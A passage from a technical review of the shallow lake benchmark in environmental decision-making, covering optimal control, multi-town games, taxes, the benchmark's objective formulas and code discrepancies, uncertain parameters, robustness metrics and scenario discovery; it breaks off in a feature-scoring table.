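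The discount rate also affects how a planner behaves when the lake is between the two states. Wagener reports that at low rates there is usually a Skiba point, and the planner moves away from it quickly in either direction. At high rates the optimal emission often changes smoothly with the phosphorus level, and an unstable steady state replaces the Skiba point. An impatient planner who starts near that state therefore puts off the decision, holding the lake there for a long time before steering towards clean or polluted water.

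### Random shocks and uneven lakes

The planner's lake has so far had no randomness. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (Koutsimpela and Loulakis, 2023) lets the rate of loss, rather than the natural inflow, fluctuate at random, so shocks are larger in a dirtier lake. It builds on *The Deterministic and Stochastic Shallow Lake Problem* (Kossioris, Loulakis and Souganidis, 2017) and extends that paper's mathematics to other recycling curves.

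With random shocks, the starting level no longer determines the lake's future. Even under optimal management, a run of shocks eventually moves a clean lake into the polluted state, and another run later moves it back. Koutsimpela and Loulakis therefore computed the share of time the lake spends at each phosphorus level in the long run. They also showed that the problem has a finite answer only if the variance of the noise, σ², is below ρ + 2b. With stronger noise, expected damage grows faster than discounting reduces it.

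*Optimal control, viscosity approximation and Arrhenius Law for the shallow lake problem* (2024) proves that a best plan exists, both with and without noise. Earlier authors had usually assumed this. The paper also extends Arrhenius' law to managed systems with Skiba points. The law relates the waiting time for a random jump to the size of the barrier and the strength of the noise.

The model also assumes that the whole lake has one phosphorus level. Graß and Uecker (2016), in *Optimal management and spatial patterns in a distributed shallow lake model*, let phosphorus spread gradually across the lake and let the planner set emissions separately at each point. Many steady states with cleaner and dirtier patches satisfy the necessary conditions for optimality, but none was optimal for the parameters studied, so a planner would do better to steer the lake to a uniform state. That supports the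 single-level model, at least for those parameters. However, the same method applied to a model of vegetation and water produced patchy optimal states.

### Several towns on one lake

Now suppose that n towns share the lake. Each town keeps the full benefit of its own emissions, but the damage falls on all of them. Mäler and colleagues show that if each town considers only its own welfare and commits to a schedule of emissions in advance, the outcome is the same as if one planner ran the lake with a damage weight of c/n. This outcome is an open-loop Nash equilibrium, meaning that no town can gain by changing its schedule while the others keep theirs.

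With two towns, b = 0.6 and c = 1, the table's row for c = 0.5 applies. If each town keeps its emissions constant forever, there are two equilibria. In the clean one, the phosphorus level is 0.36 and each town's welfare is −3.11, almost the same as under cooperation. In the polluted one, the level is 1.51 and each town's welfare is −4.53. Being in the polluted equilibrium instead of the clean one lowers each town's welfare by about 1.4, which is as bad for a town as cutting its emissions by three quarters with no improvement in the water.

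Wagener shows that when towns care differently about the lake, cooperating towns should use the average of their damage weights c₁, c₂, …, whereas competing towns behave like a planner whose weight is 1 / (1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + …). Under competition, the town that cares least therefore has the most influence on the result. If one town's weight is 2 and the other's is 0.5, the average is 1.25 and the competitive weight is 0.4.

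Repeated dealings can support cooperation. Wagener describes an analysis by Brock and de Zeeuw in which every town promises to cooperate until one of them cheats, and then to play a Nash equilibrium for ever. Let W_C be a town's yearly welfare under cooperation, W_D its welfare in the year it cheats and W_N its welfare afterwards. Cheating doesn't pay if the discount factor is at least

(W_D − W_C) / (W_D − W_N)

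In the two-town example, the threat of the clean equilibrium works only if the discount factor is above about 0.63, while the threat of the polluted one works above 0.007, so it would restrain even a town that cares almost nothing about the future. But the towns that carry out this threat also ruin their own lake, and Wagener doubts they would.

The towns may also adjust their emissions to the state of the lake. Mäler and colleagues expected this to make things worse, because a town that knows the others will cut back when the lake gets dirtier can emit more and leave part of the correction to them. Their argument covered only the clean region and depended on conditions they could not confirm. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2025) develops a numerical method that can handle strategies that jump at certain phosphorus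 levels, and applies it to the usual lake and to one that tracks phosphorus in the mud separately. When mud phosphorus is tracked separately, an equilibrium in which towns respond to the lake's state can be close to the cooperative outcome, so the earlier pessimism doesn't hold in general.

### What a tax can repair

A tax on emissions can make each town pay for the harm it does to the others. The ideal tax equals the shadow cost to everyone minus the shadow cost to the town itself, and it changes continuously as the lake changes. Mäler and colleagues thought this would be very hard to administer, so they studied a constant tax of (n − 1)/a*, where a* is total emissions at the cooperative steady state.

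With two towns, the constant tax leads the lake to the cooperative steady state even from the polluted equilibrium, though not by the best path. With 100 towns, the tax can fail, and a lake that starts out dirty may settle at a phosphorus level of 1.00 instead of 0.35.

The reason is that the tax makes up a larger share of each town's costs when there are more towns. At the cooperative steady state with two towns, half the cost to a town of emitting another unit is tax, and half is damage to its own welfare, which varies with the state of the lake. With 100 towns, 99 per cent is tax, so total emissions stay near 0.101 whatever the state of the lake. That is low enough to keep a clean lake clean, but cleaning a polluted lake requires a temporary cut to below 0.090. *On the optimal taxation of common-pool resources* (Kossioris, Plexousakis and colleagues, 2011) addresses this with taxes that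 depend on the state of the lake, and gives an algorithm for calculating them. No tax on emissions can clean an irreversible lake once it is polluted.

Calculating any of these taxes also requires the towns to agree on c and ρ. Singh and colleagues add that a single welfare formula can omit losses such as the disappearance of a species, and that the policy that maximizes it can destroy the ecosystem. The later benchmark removes the damage term from the benefit formula. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses a formula that contains only the gain from emissions and a discount factor.

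## The benchmark's objectives and the versions in use

Ward and colleagues replaced the planner's single measure of welfare with four separate scores: the peak phosphorus level, the town's economic benefit, the reliability of staying below the critical level, and the steadiness of emissions. Most later work uses some version of these objectives, but the versions differ enough to change the numbers. (Figures without a named source are again the author's own calculations. They use the standard lake, with b = 0.42, q = 2 and, unless stated otherwise, a steady natural inflow of 0.02.)

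### The four formulas

A policy runs for T years in each of N realizations. In year t of realization n, the phosphorus level is X(t,n) and the emission is a(t,n). Bartholomew and Kwakkel give the following definitions.

Peak phosphorus, which should be as low as possible, is

max over t of (1/N) · Σₙ X(t,n)

This formula averages across the realizations for each year and then takes the highest yearly average, so it can hide a few disasters. If 93 of 100 lakes stay near 0.21 while the other seven tip and settle near 2.02, the average is 0.34, well below a critical level of 0.545. Nineteen of the 100 lakes would have to tip before the average passed that level.

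Discounted benefit, which should be as high as possible, is

(1/N) · Σₙ Σₜ α · a(t,n) · δ^t

The usual values are α = 0.4 and δ = 0.98, and the first year is t = 0. A fixed schedule has the same emissions in every realization, so calculating its benefit doesn't require simulating the lake.

Reliability, also to be maximised, is

(1/(N·T)) · Σₙ Σₜ θ(t,n)

where θ is 1 if X(t,n) is below the critical level and 0 otherwise. Because θ looks at each realization separately, reliability registers the seven ruined lakes that the averaged peak conceals.

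Inertia, the last score to be maximised, is

(1/(N·T)) · Σₙ Σₜ φ(t,n)

where φ is 1 if the emission differs from the previous year's by less than 0.01 in either direction, and 0 otherwise. Ward and colleagues described this objective differently, as minimising the probability of a drastic reduction in a given year. Under their description only sharp cuts count against a policy, and the town may raise its emissions as abruptly as it likes.

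### Drawing the natural inflow

The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows the ordinary bell curve. To get inflows with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual code draws a normally distributed number with

mean ln(m² / √(m² + s²)) and variance ln(1 + s²/m²)

and raises e to that power. Bartholomew and Kwakkel's reference scenario has m = 0.02 and s = 0.0017, which puts 95 per cent of years between 0.017 and 0.024. The draws are independent, so a wet year says nothing about the next one. A hundred realizations of a hundred years take 10,000 draws.

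A sample of 100 realizations gives only a rough estimate of reliability. If each realization has a 5 per cent chance of tipping early on, the estimate will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, so a policy that should fail a 95 per cent requirement may pass it. Singh and colleagues accepted this noise during the search, where they tested each candidate on 100 series sampled from a pool of 10,000. They then scored the final policies again on the whole pool.

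The newest code in the EMA Workbench, an open-source Python toolkit, handles the noise differently. In a copy from June 2026, *lake_models.py* starts the random number generator from the same default seed at every evaluation, so all candidate policies are tested on the same 100 series. No policy can now score better than another just because it was given drier years. But the search may favour policies that happen to suit those series, and only a test on new series would show whether it had.

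Singh and colleagues list nine inflow distributions in a table with "standard deviations" from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. Used as printed, these values would make the inflow practically constant. They make sense as variances, which is how the paper's figure plots the same distributions, and correspond to standard deviations between 0.001 and 0.003. *Lake problem (multiobjective) in python with Borg wrapper* (cocomice, 2014), an online Python version of the four-objective problem, supports this reading. Its inflow has a mean of about 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.0031, close to the square root of 10⁻⁵.

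### A ruined lake costs nothing in the benefit score

Discounted benefit depends on emissions but not on the lake's phosphorus level. With α = 0.4 and δ = 0.98 over 100 years, a constant annual emission gives a benefit of about 17.35 times its size. Emitting the maximum of 0.1 every year therefore gives 1.73, and emitting the sustainable 0.026 gives 0.45. Emitting the maximum tips the lake in year 7 and has a reliability of 7 per cent, but its benefit is the same as if the lake had stayed clear.

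Singh and colleagues kept the economists' damage term. In their version each year contributes αa − βX², with α = 0.4 and β = 0.08, and the ranking reverses:

| Constant emission | Benefit without damage | Benefit with damage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73 | −11.6 | 7% |
| 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 100% |

Once the lake under heavy emissions has settled in its polluted state, each year brings a gain of 0.04 and damage of 0.42.

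The damage term also changes what a town should do after the lake has tipped into its polluted state. Cutting emissions from 0.1 to zero lowers the polluted equilibrium only from 2.28 to 1.92. With the damage term, that small improvement is eventually worth 0.12 a year, three times the benefit the town gives up, so the town should stop emitting. Without the term, the town loses all its remaining benefit by making the cut, and reliability does not improve. Only the peak phosphorus score can improve, and only if the town makes the cut before phosphorus peaks.

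There is a good argument for leaving the damage out of the benefit score, since peak phosphorus and reliability already measure the harm. The score then represents only the interests of the town's farms and industry, which the parties can weigh against other interests. The omission is a problem only if someone reads the score as the town's welfare. Singh and colleagues considered separate objectives for financial benefits and losses but dropped the idea, partly because losses followed average phosphorus so closely that objectives for the two would have been nearly duplicates, and partly because they wanted to keep the standard welfare measure for comparison.

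No policy can earn more than the one that always emits 0.1, so no other policy can beat it on every objective, and it belongs in the Pareto-approximate set however much it pollutes the lake. Some versions exclude it by requiring a minimum reliability, which is 95 per cent in the code that cocomice posted. The fixed-schedule search in EMA Workbench's *optimization_lake_model_intertemporal.py* has no such requirement. Its only constraint is that peak phosphorus stay at or below 5, a level the standard lake never approaches, even under maximum emissions.

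### The incentive to pollute at the end

The simulation stops after 100 years, and nothing that happens later affects any score. Suppose the town emits 0.026 a year for 95 years, which brings the lake to 0.21, and then emits 0.1 in each of the last five years. The phosphorus level climbs to 0.28, 0.36, 0.44 and finally 0.54, just below the critical level of 0.545. Reliability is still 100 per cent, and the benefit is 0.47, compared with 0.45 if the town had emitted 0.026 every year. But the lake is already past the true point of no return, 0.453, and will cross the critical level the next year even if all emissions stop.

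Five emissions produced only four new phosphorus levels because the fixed-schedule code applies each emission to the next year's level, and the simulation ends before the last one is applied. The last emission adds a little benefit without harming the lake on any score, so a search is likely to set it high.

A reliability requirement of 95 per cent allows a longer period of high emissions at the end. If the town emits 0.1 in each of the last ten years, the lake is above the critical level in exactly five of them, the most the requirement allows, and the benefit reaches 0.49.

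Some of the other scores discourage this. Peak phosphorus rises from 0.21 to 0.54 in the five-year binge, and a version of inertia that penalises sharp rises in emissions counts one violation, though the version that penalises only cuts counts none. Discounting also weakens the incentive, since an emission in the final year is worth only 14 per cent as much as the same emission in the first. A feedback rule based only on the phosphorus level doesn't take account of the date, so it can't be used to time a binge for the final years. Comparing fixed schedules with feedback rules therefore gives the schedules a small advantage that no real town would have.

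The damage term doesn't remove the problem, because the version by Singh and colleagues also stops counting at year 100. One of its objectives is the undiscounted welfare of the last 50 years, intended to represent future generations, but it leaves out people who live after year 100. In a university exercise, *BEE 4750 Lab 4* (2023), students maximise average emissions without discounting, so late emissions are worth as much as early ones. At most 10 per cent of the lakes may be past the critical level at the end. The check comes after the last emission has entered the water, so every emission can affect the result, but that last emission's effects in later years still aren't counted.

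A simple remedy would be to run the simulation for some decades after the last decision, with emissions at zero, and count those years in the reliability score.

### How the versions differ

Singh and colleagues used five objectives: discounted welfare including damage, average phosphorus over all years, welfare in the first year, undiscounted welfare in the last 50 years, and reliability. They had no inertia objective, but the town could change its emissions only once every five years, so a policy consisted of 20 numbers. Ward and colleagues let the town choose a new emission every year. Their code, which VictoriaLynn published in *Lake Problem Diagnostics*, searches over 100 emissions, each between 0 and 0.1, with four objectives and one constraint.

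Kwakkel's Workbench example replicates the feedback-rule study by Quinn and colleagues. Its search chooses only five numbers, which set the shape of the rule. Hadjimichael, Gold and colleagues (2020) used the fixed-schedule form to demonstrate Rhodium, another Python toolkit. Its documentation shows a version with 100 yearly emissions and a minimum reliability of 95 per cent.

| Version | What the search chooses | Yearly benefit | Minimum reliability | Inertia score |
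|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 20 emissions, each kept for five years | αa − βX² | 90% | none |
| cocomice, four objectives | 100 yearly emissions | αa | 95% | share of years without a cut of 0.02 or more |
| Kwakkel, replicating Quinn and colleagues | five parameters of a feedback rule | αa | none | share of years without a rise of 0.02 or more |
| EMA Workbench, fixed schedule | 100 yearly emissions | αa | none | share of changes above 0.02 |
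| Bartholomew and Kwakkel | schedules and two kinds of feedback rule | αa | none stated | share of years with a change below 0.01 |

Smaller differences also affect the scores. Singh and colleagues used a lower critical level of 0.5. Kwakkel's example sets α to 0.41 instead of 0.4, which raises every benefit by 2.5 per cent. It also counts a first emission of 0.1 that never enters the lake, which adds another 0.041 to every policy's benefit.

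The search conditions also differ. Kwakkel's search uses b = 0.4 and gives the inflow a standard deviation of 0.01, about six times that in Bartholomew and Kwakkel's reference scenario. The inflow is then between 0.007 and 0.045 in 95 per cent of years, and the upper end of that range is more than this lake can absorb indefinitely, even without emissions. In the code that cocomice posted, the inflow averages 0.03 instead of 0.02, which reduces the sustainable constant emission from 0.026 to about 0.016 and its benefit from 0.45 to about 0.28.

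### An error in the inertia score

Two entries in the last column of the table look odd, and both come from the Workbench code. In release 2.5.3, the feedback-rule version computes

absolute(diff(decisions) < 0.02)

A misplaced bracket means the code checks whether the change is below 0.02 and then takes the absolute value of the true-or-false result, which has no effect. A cut from 0.1 to 0.01 is a change of −0.09, which is below 0.02, so the code counts the year as steady. The intended expression was presumably `absolute(diff(decisions)) < 0.02`, which would catch sharp changes in both directions.

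This version penalises only sharp rises, while Ward and colleagues wanted to penalise only sharp cuts. The code also divides the 99 changes in a century by 100, so even a constant policy scores 0.99. Bartholomew and Kwakkel set their minimum standard for inertia at 0.99, which a policy could meet under code with this ceiling only if it had no sharp change in any realization.

The fixed-schedule version in the same release places the brackets correctly, but it calculates the share of changes larger than 0.02, which is the opposite of inertia. Its example search maximises this share, so it favours policies that make such changes more often.

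The next table shows the scores of four invented policies under each definition. The third policy raises emissions from 0.01 to 0.1 in ten equal steps, drops back to 0.01 in a single year and starts again. The fourth does the reverse, lowering emissions in ten steps and then raising them all at once.

| Policy | Sharp cuts penalised | Both directions penalised | Workbench, feedback rule | Workbench, fixed schedule |
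|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Alternating between 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Slow rises, sudden cuts | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Slow cuts, sudden rises | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The third row is a problem for feedback rules. A rule that lets the town's emissions keep rising, then cuts them sharply whenever the lake nears its threshold, gets the same inertia score as one that never changes emissions, even though the objective was meant to avoid such sudden cuts.

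The same erroneous expression appears in Kwakkel's *General Introduction*, the tutorial for release 2.2.0, and remains in the feedback-rule function of the newest *lake_models.py*. The newest fixed-schedule function still returns the share of changes above 0.02, though a code comment now describes it correctly.

Not every example has this problem. Kwakkel (2017), in *robust_optimization_lake_model_dps.py*, imports the faulty function but optimises only peak phosphorus and reliability. EMA Workbench's *example_lake_model.py* scores a few random schedules without optimising them, so it no longer rewards jumps. Before optimising inertia in either example, a user would have to correct the function or the direction of the objective.

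### Which published scores can be compared

Reliability is the easiest score to compare. Two reliability results are comparable if they use the same b, q, inflow distribution and critical level. Singh and colleagues used a lower critical level, so their figures are slightly stricter. Peak phosphorus is comparable between the four-objective versions under the same conditions, but not with Singh and colleagues' figures, because they averaged the phosphorus level over all years instead of taking the highest one.

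Subtracting 0.041 from a discounted benefit in Kwakkel's example, then multiplying by 0.4/0.41, makes it comparable with results from a version that uses α = 0.4 and has no free first emission. The discount factors must also match, which they often don't when a study treats the discount factor as uncertain. No such conversion works for the welfare figures of Singh and colleagues, because those figures depend on the phosphorus level in every year.

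Published inertia scores are comparable only when the studies used the same code. Otherwise, the policies themselves have to be rescored. VictoriaLynn's repository includes the best known policies for two inflow distributions, with all 100 emissions for each, so anyone can rescore them under another definition. Rescoring a feedback rule requires running the simulation again, because the emissions depend on the inflows.

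The sizes of the Pareto-approximate sets are not comparable either, because they depend on the precision to which each search rounds the objectives. A search keeps at most one policy for each combination of rounded values. VictoriaLynn's instructions use steps of 0.01 for two objectives and 0.0001 for the other two, whereas Kwakkel's example uses 0.1 for all four. With α = 0.4, a step of 0.1 puts the benefits of constant emissions of 0.024 and 0.028 in the same interval, although the first is sustainable and the second eventually tips the lake. Hypervolume, which summarises a set in one number, depends on the precision and on every objective, so an error in inertia affects it too.

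The widely available version in SALib, a Python library that measures how strongly each uncertain input affects a model's results, differs from all the others. It is a test function that returns four scores under the familiar names, but its town emits the same amount every year, and "inertia" depends on whether that amount is below 0.02 rather than on any change in emissions. The code simulates only five years with five inflow values and divides the count of safe results by 100, so reliability can never exceed 0.25. This version works as an exercise in sensitivity analysis, but its scores can't be compared with those from any policy search.

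## The uncertain parameters and how robustness is scored

Lake studies commonly treat five quantities as deeply uncertain. The ranges below are from Bartholomew and Kwakkel, who based them on the settings most common in earlier work. *The Exploratory Modeling Workbench* (Kwakkel, 2017) used the same ranges.

| Parameter | Range | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Removal rate b | 0.1 to 0.45 | 0.42 |
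| Recycling exponent q | 2 to 4.5 | 2 |
| Mean natural inflow | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of natural inflow | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| Discount factor δ | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.98 |

The discount factor changes only the benefit score, and the other four change the lake. The reference lake is an unusual member of this family. Its removal rate is in the top tenth of the range, which makes it hardy, and its recycling exponent is the lowest allowed, which makes it fragile. (As before, figures without a named source are the author's own calculations.)

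### Sampling the ranges

Testing ten values of each parameter in every combination would take 100,000 scenarios. Most studies use Latin hypercube sampling instead. To draw five scenarios, the method cuts each parameter's range into five equal slices, so the first two slices for b run from 0.10 to 0.17 and from 0.17 to 0.24. It then picks one random value from each slice and shuffles each parameter's five values separately. The first value of every parameter goes into scenario 1, the second into scenario 2, and so on. Every slice of every range therefore appears exactly once, but a small sample could still easily miss some combinations, such as lakes with both a low b and a low q.

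To test a policy, the computer runs it through many realizations of each scenario and averages the results into one set of scores for that scenario. Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested every policy on the same 10,000 scenarios. With 100 realizations per scenario and 100 years per realization, each policy required 100 million yearly updates.

The sample spreads scenarios evenly across the parameter ranges, so a robustness score weights every part of them equally. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance of success, because nobody has claimed that a removal rate of 0.1 is as likely as one of 0.42.

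### Every lake in the ranges is irreversible

A lake is irreversible if b is below (q−1)^((q−1)/q) / q, the boundary derived earlier. The logarithm of this boundary changes with q at the rate

ln(q − 1) / q²

This is zero at q = 2 and positive for any higher q, so over the sampled range the boundary is lowest at q = 2, where it equals 0.5. The highest sampled removal rate, 0.45, is below that, so every sampled lake has a point of no return. The critical level ranges from 0.10 at b = 0.1 and q = 2 to 0.93 at b = 0.45 and q = 4.5.

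Adding hysteretic lakes requires changing more than the parameter ranges. The code in EMA Workbench's *lake_models.py* searches for the critical level between 0.01 and 1.5, and with q = 2 this search fails once b passes 0.46. When b is above 0.5, there is no critical level, so the reliability score would need a new definition.

### Lakes that nobody can save

A clean lake can absorb inflow only up to the peak of its net removal. If natural inflow alone is above that peak, the lake tips even if the town never emits anything. To find the peak, set the slope of net removal to zero and write u for X^q. This gives a pair of formulas, one for the removal rate and one for M, the largest constant inflow the lake can take:

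b = q · u^((q−1)/q) / (1 + u)²

M = u · (q − 1 − u) / (1 + u)²

M is 0.0025 at b = 0.1 and q = 2, a quarter of the lowest mean inflow in the sample. It is 0.18 at b = 0.45 and q = 4.5, more than three times the highest mean inflow.

The formulas also give the unwinnable share, which is the share of the parameter ranges where mean inflow exceeds M. For a given q and mean inflow, setting M equal to that inflow produces a quadratic equation in u, whose smaller solution gives the removal rate below which the lake is lost. Averaging the results over eight values of q and five values of mean inflow with Simpson's rule gives an unwinnable share of 23 per cent. This calculation assumes that inflow stays constant at its mean. The table shows how the share depends on each parameter when the others vary over their full ranges.

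| Parameter | Unwinnable at the bottom of its range | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate b | 86% | 12% | 0% |
| Recycling exponent q | 67% | 18% | 6% |
| Mean natural inflow | 4% | 23% | 43% |

A lake with an inflow barely above M can take more than 80 years to cross its critical level, and it would then still pass a reliability standard of 80 per cent. Allowing for this lowers the share by one or two percentage points.

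In the Workbench code, feedback rules cannot set emissions below 0.01 a year, which raises their share of unwinnable scenarios to 33 per cent. They are therefore at a disadvantage in about a tenth of all scenarios when compared with a fixed schedule that can cut emissions to zero.

The unwinnable share also depends heavily on where the ranges end. If the range for mean inflow ended at 0.03 instead of 0.05, the share would fall from 23 to 13 per cent. Singh and colleagues varied only the inflow and kept b at 0.42 and q at 2, so none of their nine distributions makes the lake unwinnable.

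The search for policies can also include unwinnable lakes. Bartholomew and Kwakkel picked 12 difficult scenarios, in which earlier policies had failed, and searched for new policies in each. Mean inflow is above M in five of the 12, and below it by only about 0.001 or less in another two. In those five lakes, a search can find policies that delay the collapse, but none that prevent it.

### Standards that no policy can meet

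The minimum standards make additional scenarios unwinnable. Bartholomew and Kwakkel required a discounted benefit of at least 0.75, a reliability of at least 80 per cent, an inertia of at least 0.99 and a peak phosphorus score below the critical level.

The highest possible benefit comes from emitting 0.1 every year. With α = 0.4, it is

0.04 · (1 − δ^100) / (1 − δ)

At δ = 0.93 this maximum is 0.57, so no policy can reach 0.75. The maximum reaches 0.75 only when δ is at least about 0.947, which rules out 28 per cent of the scenarios. Even in the reference scenario, a constant emission has to be at least 0.043 to reach 0.75, and the lake can take only about 0.026.

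Bartholomew and Kwakkel score each objective separately, so the best possible scores are about 0.78 for reliability and 0.72 for benefit. Singh and colleagues count a success only when a policy meets all its standards at once. Under that rule, no policy could score above about 0.55 on Bartholomew and Kwakkel's standards. The highest achievable score would be even lower, because many of the remaining lakes can't absorb the emissions needed for a benefit of 0.75.

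A ceiling like this affects how a robustness score should be interpreted, but not which policy scores higher, since all policies fail in the same unwinnable scenarios. A score of 0.60 may look mediocre, but if only 78 per cent of the scenarios are winnable, the policy succeeds in more than three quarters of those. Reporting the ceiling next to the score would prevent this misunderstanding.

### Ways of scoring robustness

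Suppose f(p,s) is the performance of policy p in scenario s, with higher values better, and there are n scenarios. The main measures are:

- **Share meeting the standards** (also called satisficing, or the domain criterion): the number of scenarios in which f(p,s) reaches the minimum, divided by n. With several objectives, the policy may have to reach every minimum at once.
- **Worst case**: min over s of f(p,s).
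- **Regret**: r(p,s) = max over p′ of f(p′,s) − f(p,s), the amount by which the policy falls short of the best available policy in that scenario. Analysts then take the largest regret or the average.
- **Mean and spread**: the mean of f(p,s) over the scenarios, with its standard deviation. Some analysts divide the mean by the standard deviation and call the result the signal-to-noise ratio.

Two simple policies show how these measures can disagree. The steady policy emits 0.03 every year for 100 years. The late policy emits nothing for 50 years and then 0.06 a year for the next 50, so both emit the same total. The table gives their reliability in five lakes with parameters from the sampled ranges, with natural inflow held constant at its mean.

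| Lake | b | q | Mean inflow | Steady policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.02 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.02 | 100% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.01 | 100% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.01 | 15% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.03 | 4% | 10% |

Lakes 2 and 3 can absorb 0.03 a year from the town but not 0.06. Lake 4 can't absorb either amount, so the late policy does better there only because it starts later. No policy succeeds in Lake 5.

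| Measure | Steady policy | Late policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with reliability of at least 80% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | steady |
| Mean reliability | 63.8% | 60.2% | steady |
| Average regret, in percentage points | 9.4 | 13.0 | steady |
| Largest regret, in percentage points | 41 | 35 | late |
| Worst case | 4% | 10% | late |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 44.5 | 29.1 | late |
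| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.4 | 2.1 | late |

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain such disagreements by breaking every measure into the same steps. A measure may first convert performance into, for example, regret or a pass/fail result. It then selects which scenarios count and combines them into one number. The worst case and the mean both keep the raw reliability, but the worst case selects a single lake while the mean uses all five. Measures that concentrate more on bad scenarios are more risk-averse, and here the risk-averse measures favour the late policy.

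Each measure has weaknesses on this problem. The worst case depends entirely on lake 5, which neither policy can save. Without lake 5, the worst cases would be 15 and 56 per cent, a more useful comparison. The sampled ranges contain many lakes that no policy can save, so the worst case over a large sample will nearly always come from one of them. Regret is less affected by these lakes because the best available policy also fails there, which keeps regret small. But regret depends on which policies are in the comparison, so adding a third policy can reverse the order of the first two.

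The share meeting the standards doesn't measure how badly a policy fails. A reliability of 79 per cent counts the same as one of 4 per cent. Lowering the standard here from 80 to 50 per cent would put the late policy ahead, by four lakes to three. The plain mean assumes that all scenarios are equally likely, although under deep uncertainty their probabilities are supposed to be unknown.

The signal-to-noise ratio, which Kwakkel applies to reliability in the Workbench's example of robust optimisation, has a more serious problem, which is that a consistently bad policy can score highly. A policy with a reliability between 20 and 22 per cent in every lake would score at least 20 and easily beat both policies in the table.

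McPhail and colleagues recommend choosing a robustness measure based on whether the decision maker cares about absolute performance or regret, how risk-averse they are, and whether they want high performance or little variation. For a town with agreed limits on pollution, the share of scenarios in which a policy meets those limits is a natural choice. The score depends on the scenarios as well as the formula, as the unwinnable lakes show. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of scenarios in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, noting that planners can select them in many ways.

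### Finding the conditions under which a policy fails

Analysts use scenario discovery to find a short description of the lakes in which a policy fails, since a robustness score doesn't identify them. They label every scenario as a case of interest or not, usually according to whether the policy failed, and an algorithm searches for parameter ranges that contain most of the cases of interest and few other scenarios.

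The Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, starts with a box that contains every scenario. At each step it tries cutting a thin slice off each side, and it makes the cut that leaves a box with the highest proportion of cases of interest. It's "patient" because each cut removes only a small part of the data, so one bad cut does little damage. This produces a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst chooses one.

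Two numbers guide the choice. Coverage is the share of all cases of interest that fall inside the box, and density is the share of scenarios inside the box that are cases of interest. Applied to the unwinnable lakes, they work out like this:

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 100% | 23% |
| b below 0.2 | 73% | 59% |
| b below 0.2 and q below 3 | 43% | 87% |

The smallest box reliably indicates unwinnable lakes but leaves out more than half of them. The middle one includes most of them but also includes many winnable ones. No box can have both high coverage and high density here, because a box has flat sides and the boundary, where mean inflow equals M, is a curved surface that runs diagonally through the ranges.

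Classification and regression trees (CART) split the scenarios repeatedly instead of shrinking a box. A first split at b = 0.2 would produce a lower group in which 59 per cent of the lakes are unwinnable and an upper group in which 9 per cent are. Splitting the lower group again at q = 3 would produce one group in which 87 per cent of the lakes are unwinnable and another in which 40 per cent are. A tree describes the whole sample, including the safe regions, but it can take many splits to approximate a curved boundary.

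### Measuring how much each parameter matters

Variance-based sensitivity analysis asks how much of the variation in a result comes from each parameter. If Y is the result, the first-order Sobol index of parameter i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | i]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, fix the parameter at one value, average the result over all the others, and repeat for other values. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. The total-order index also includes the parameter's interactions with the others:

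T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all parameters except i]) / Var(Y)

A parameter with a total-order index of zero can be fixed at any value without affecting the result.

Suppose Y is 1 if a lake is unwinnable and 0 if it isn't. The boundary then gives first-order indices of about 0.37 for the removal rate b, 0.15 for the recycling exponent q and 0.08 for mean inflow. The indices for the other two parameters are zero, because this calculation keeps inflow at its mean and the discount factor has no effect on the lake. The remaining 0.40 comes from interactions, which an analysis of one parameter at a time would miss. For example, a low b is much more dangerous when q is also low.

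### What the software found on the lake

The EMA Workbench, Rhodium and OpenMORDM are open-source toolkits that automate this work. Hadka, Herman and colleagues (2015) introduced OpenMORDM in *An open source framework for many-objective robust decision making*. It is written in R, and its project page lists custom robustness criteria, PRIM and CART among its features. The Workbench and Rhodium are Python libraries that use SALib for Sobol indices. The Workbench can run models built in Vensim, NetLogo and Excel, and Rhodium connects to C, C++, Fortran, R and Excel.

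Hadjimichael and colleagues took one policy from a Rhodium search, tested it in 100 Latin hypercube scenarios and counted a reliability of at least 90 per cent as success. With both PRIM and CART, they found that b and q decide whether the policy succeeds. They explain that these two parameters set the tipping point, and add that Quinn and colleagues had reached the same result.

The analytic boundary is consistent with this and shows why mean inflow matters less. A constant emission is safe for the lake in the long run if it is below M minus mean inflow. Over the sampled ranges, M varies by about 0.18 while mean inflow varies by 0.04, so differences in b and q usually determine the outcome. Mean inflow would matter more if its range were wider or the range of b were narrower.

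Kwakkel's analysis seems to give a different answer. He generated four random policies and ran each in 1,000 scenarios, with 150 realizations per scenario. A machine-learning method called feature scoring, which fits many randomised decision trees and measures how much each input helps them predict the result, gave these scores for the phosphorus level at the end of the simulation:

| Input | Score |
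|---|---|
| Removal rate b | 0.889 |
| Recycling exponent q | 0.067 |
| Mean natural inflow | 0.022 |
| Policy | 0.015 |
| Discount factor | 0.003 |
| Standard deviation of natural inflow | 0.003 |

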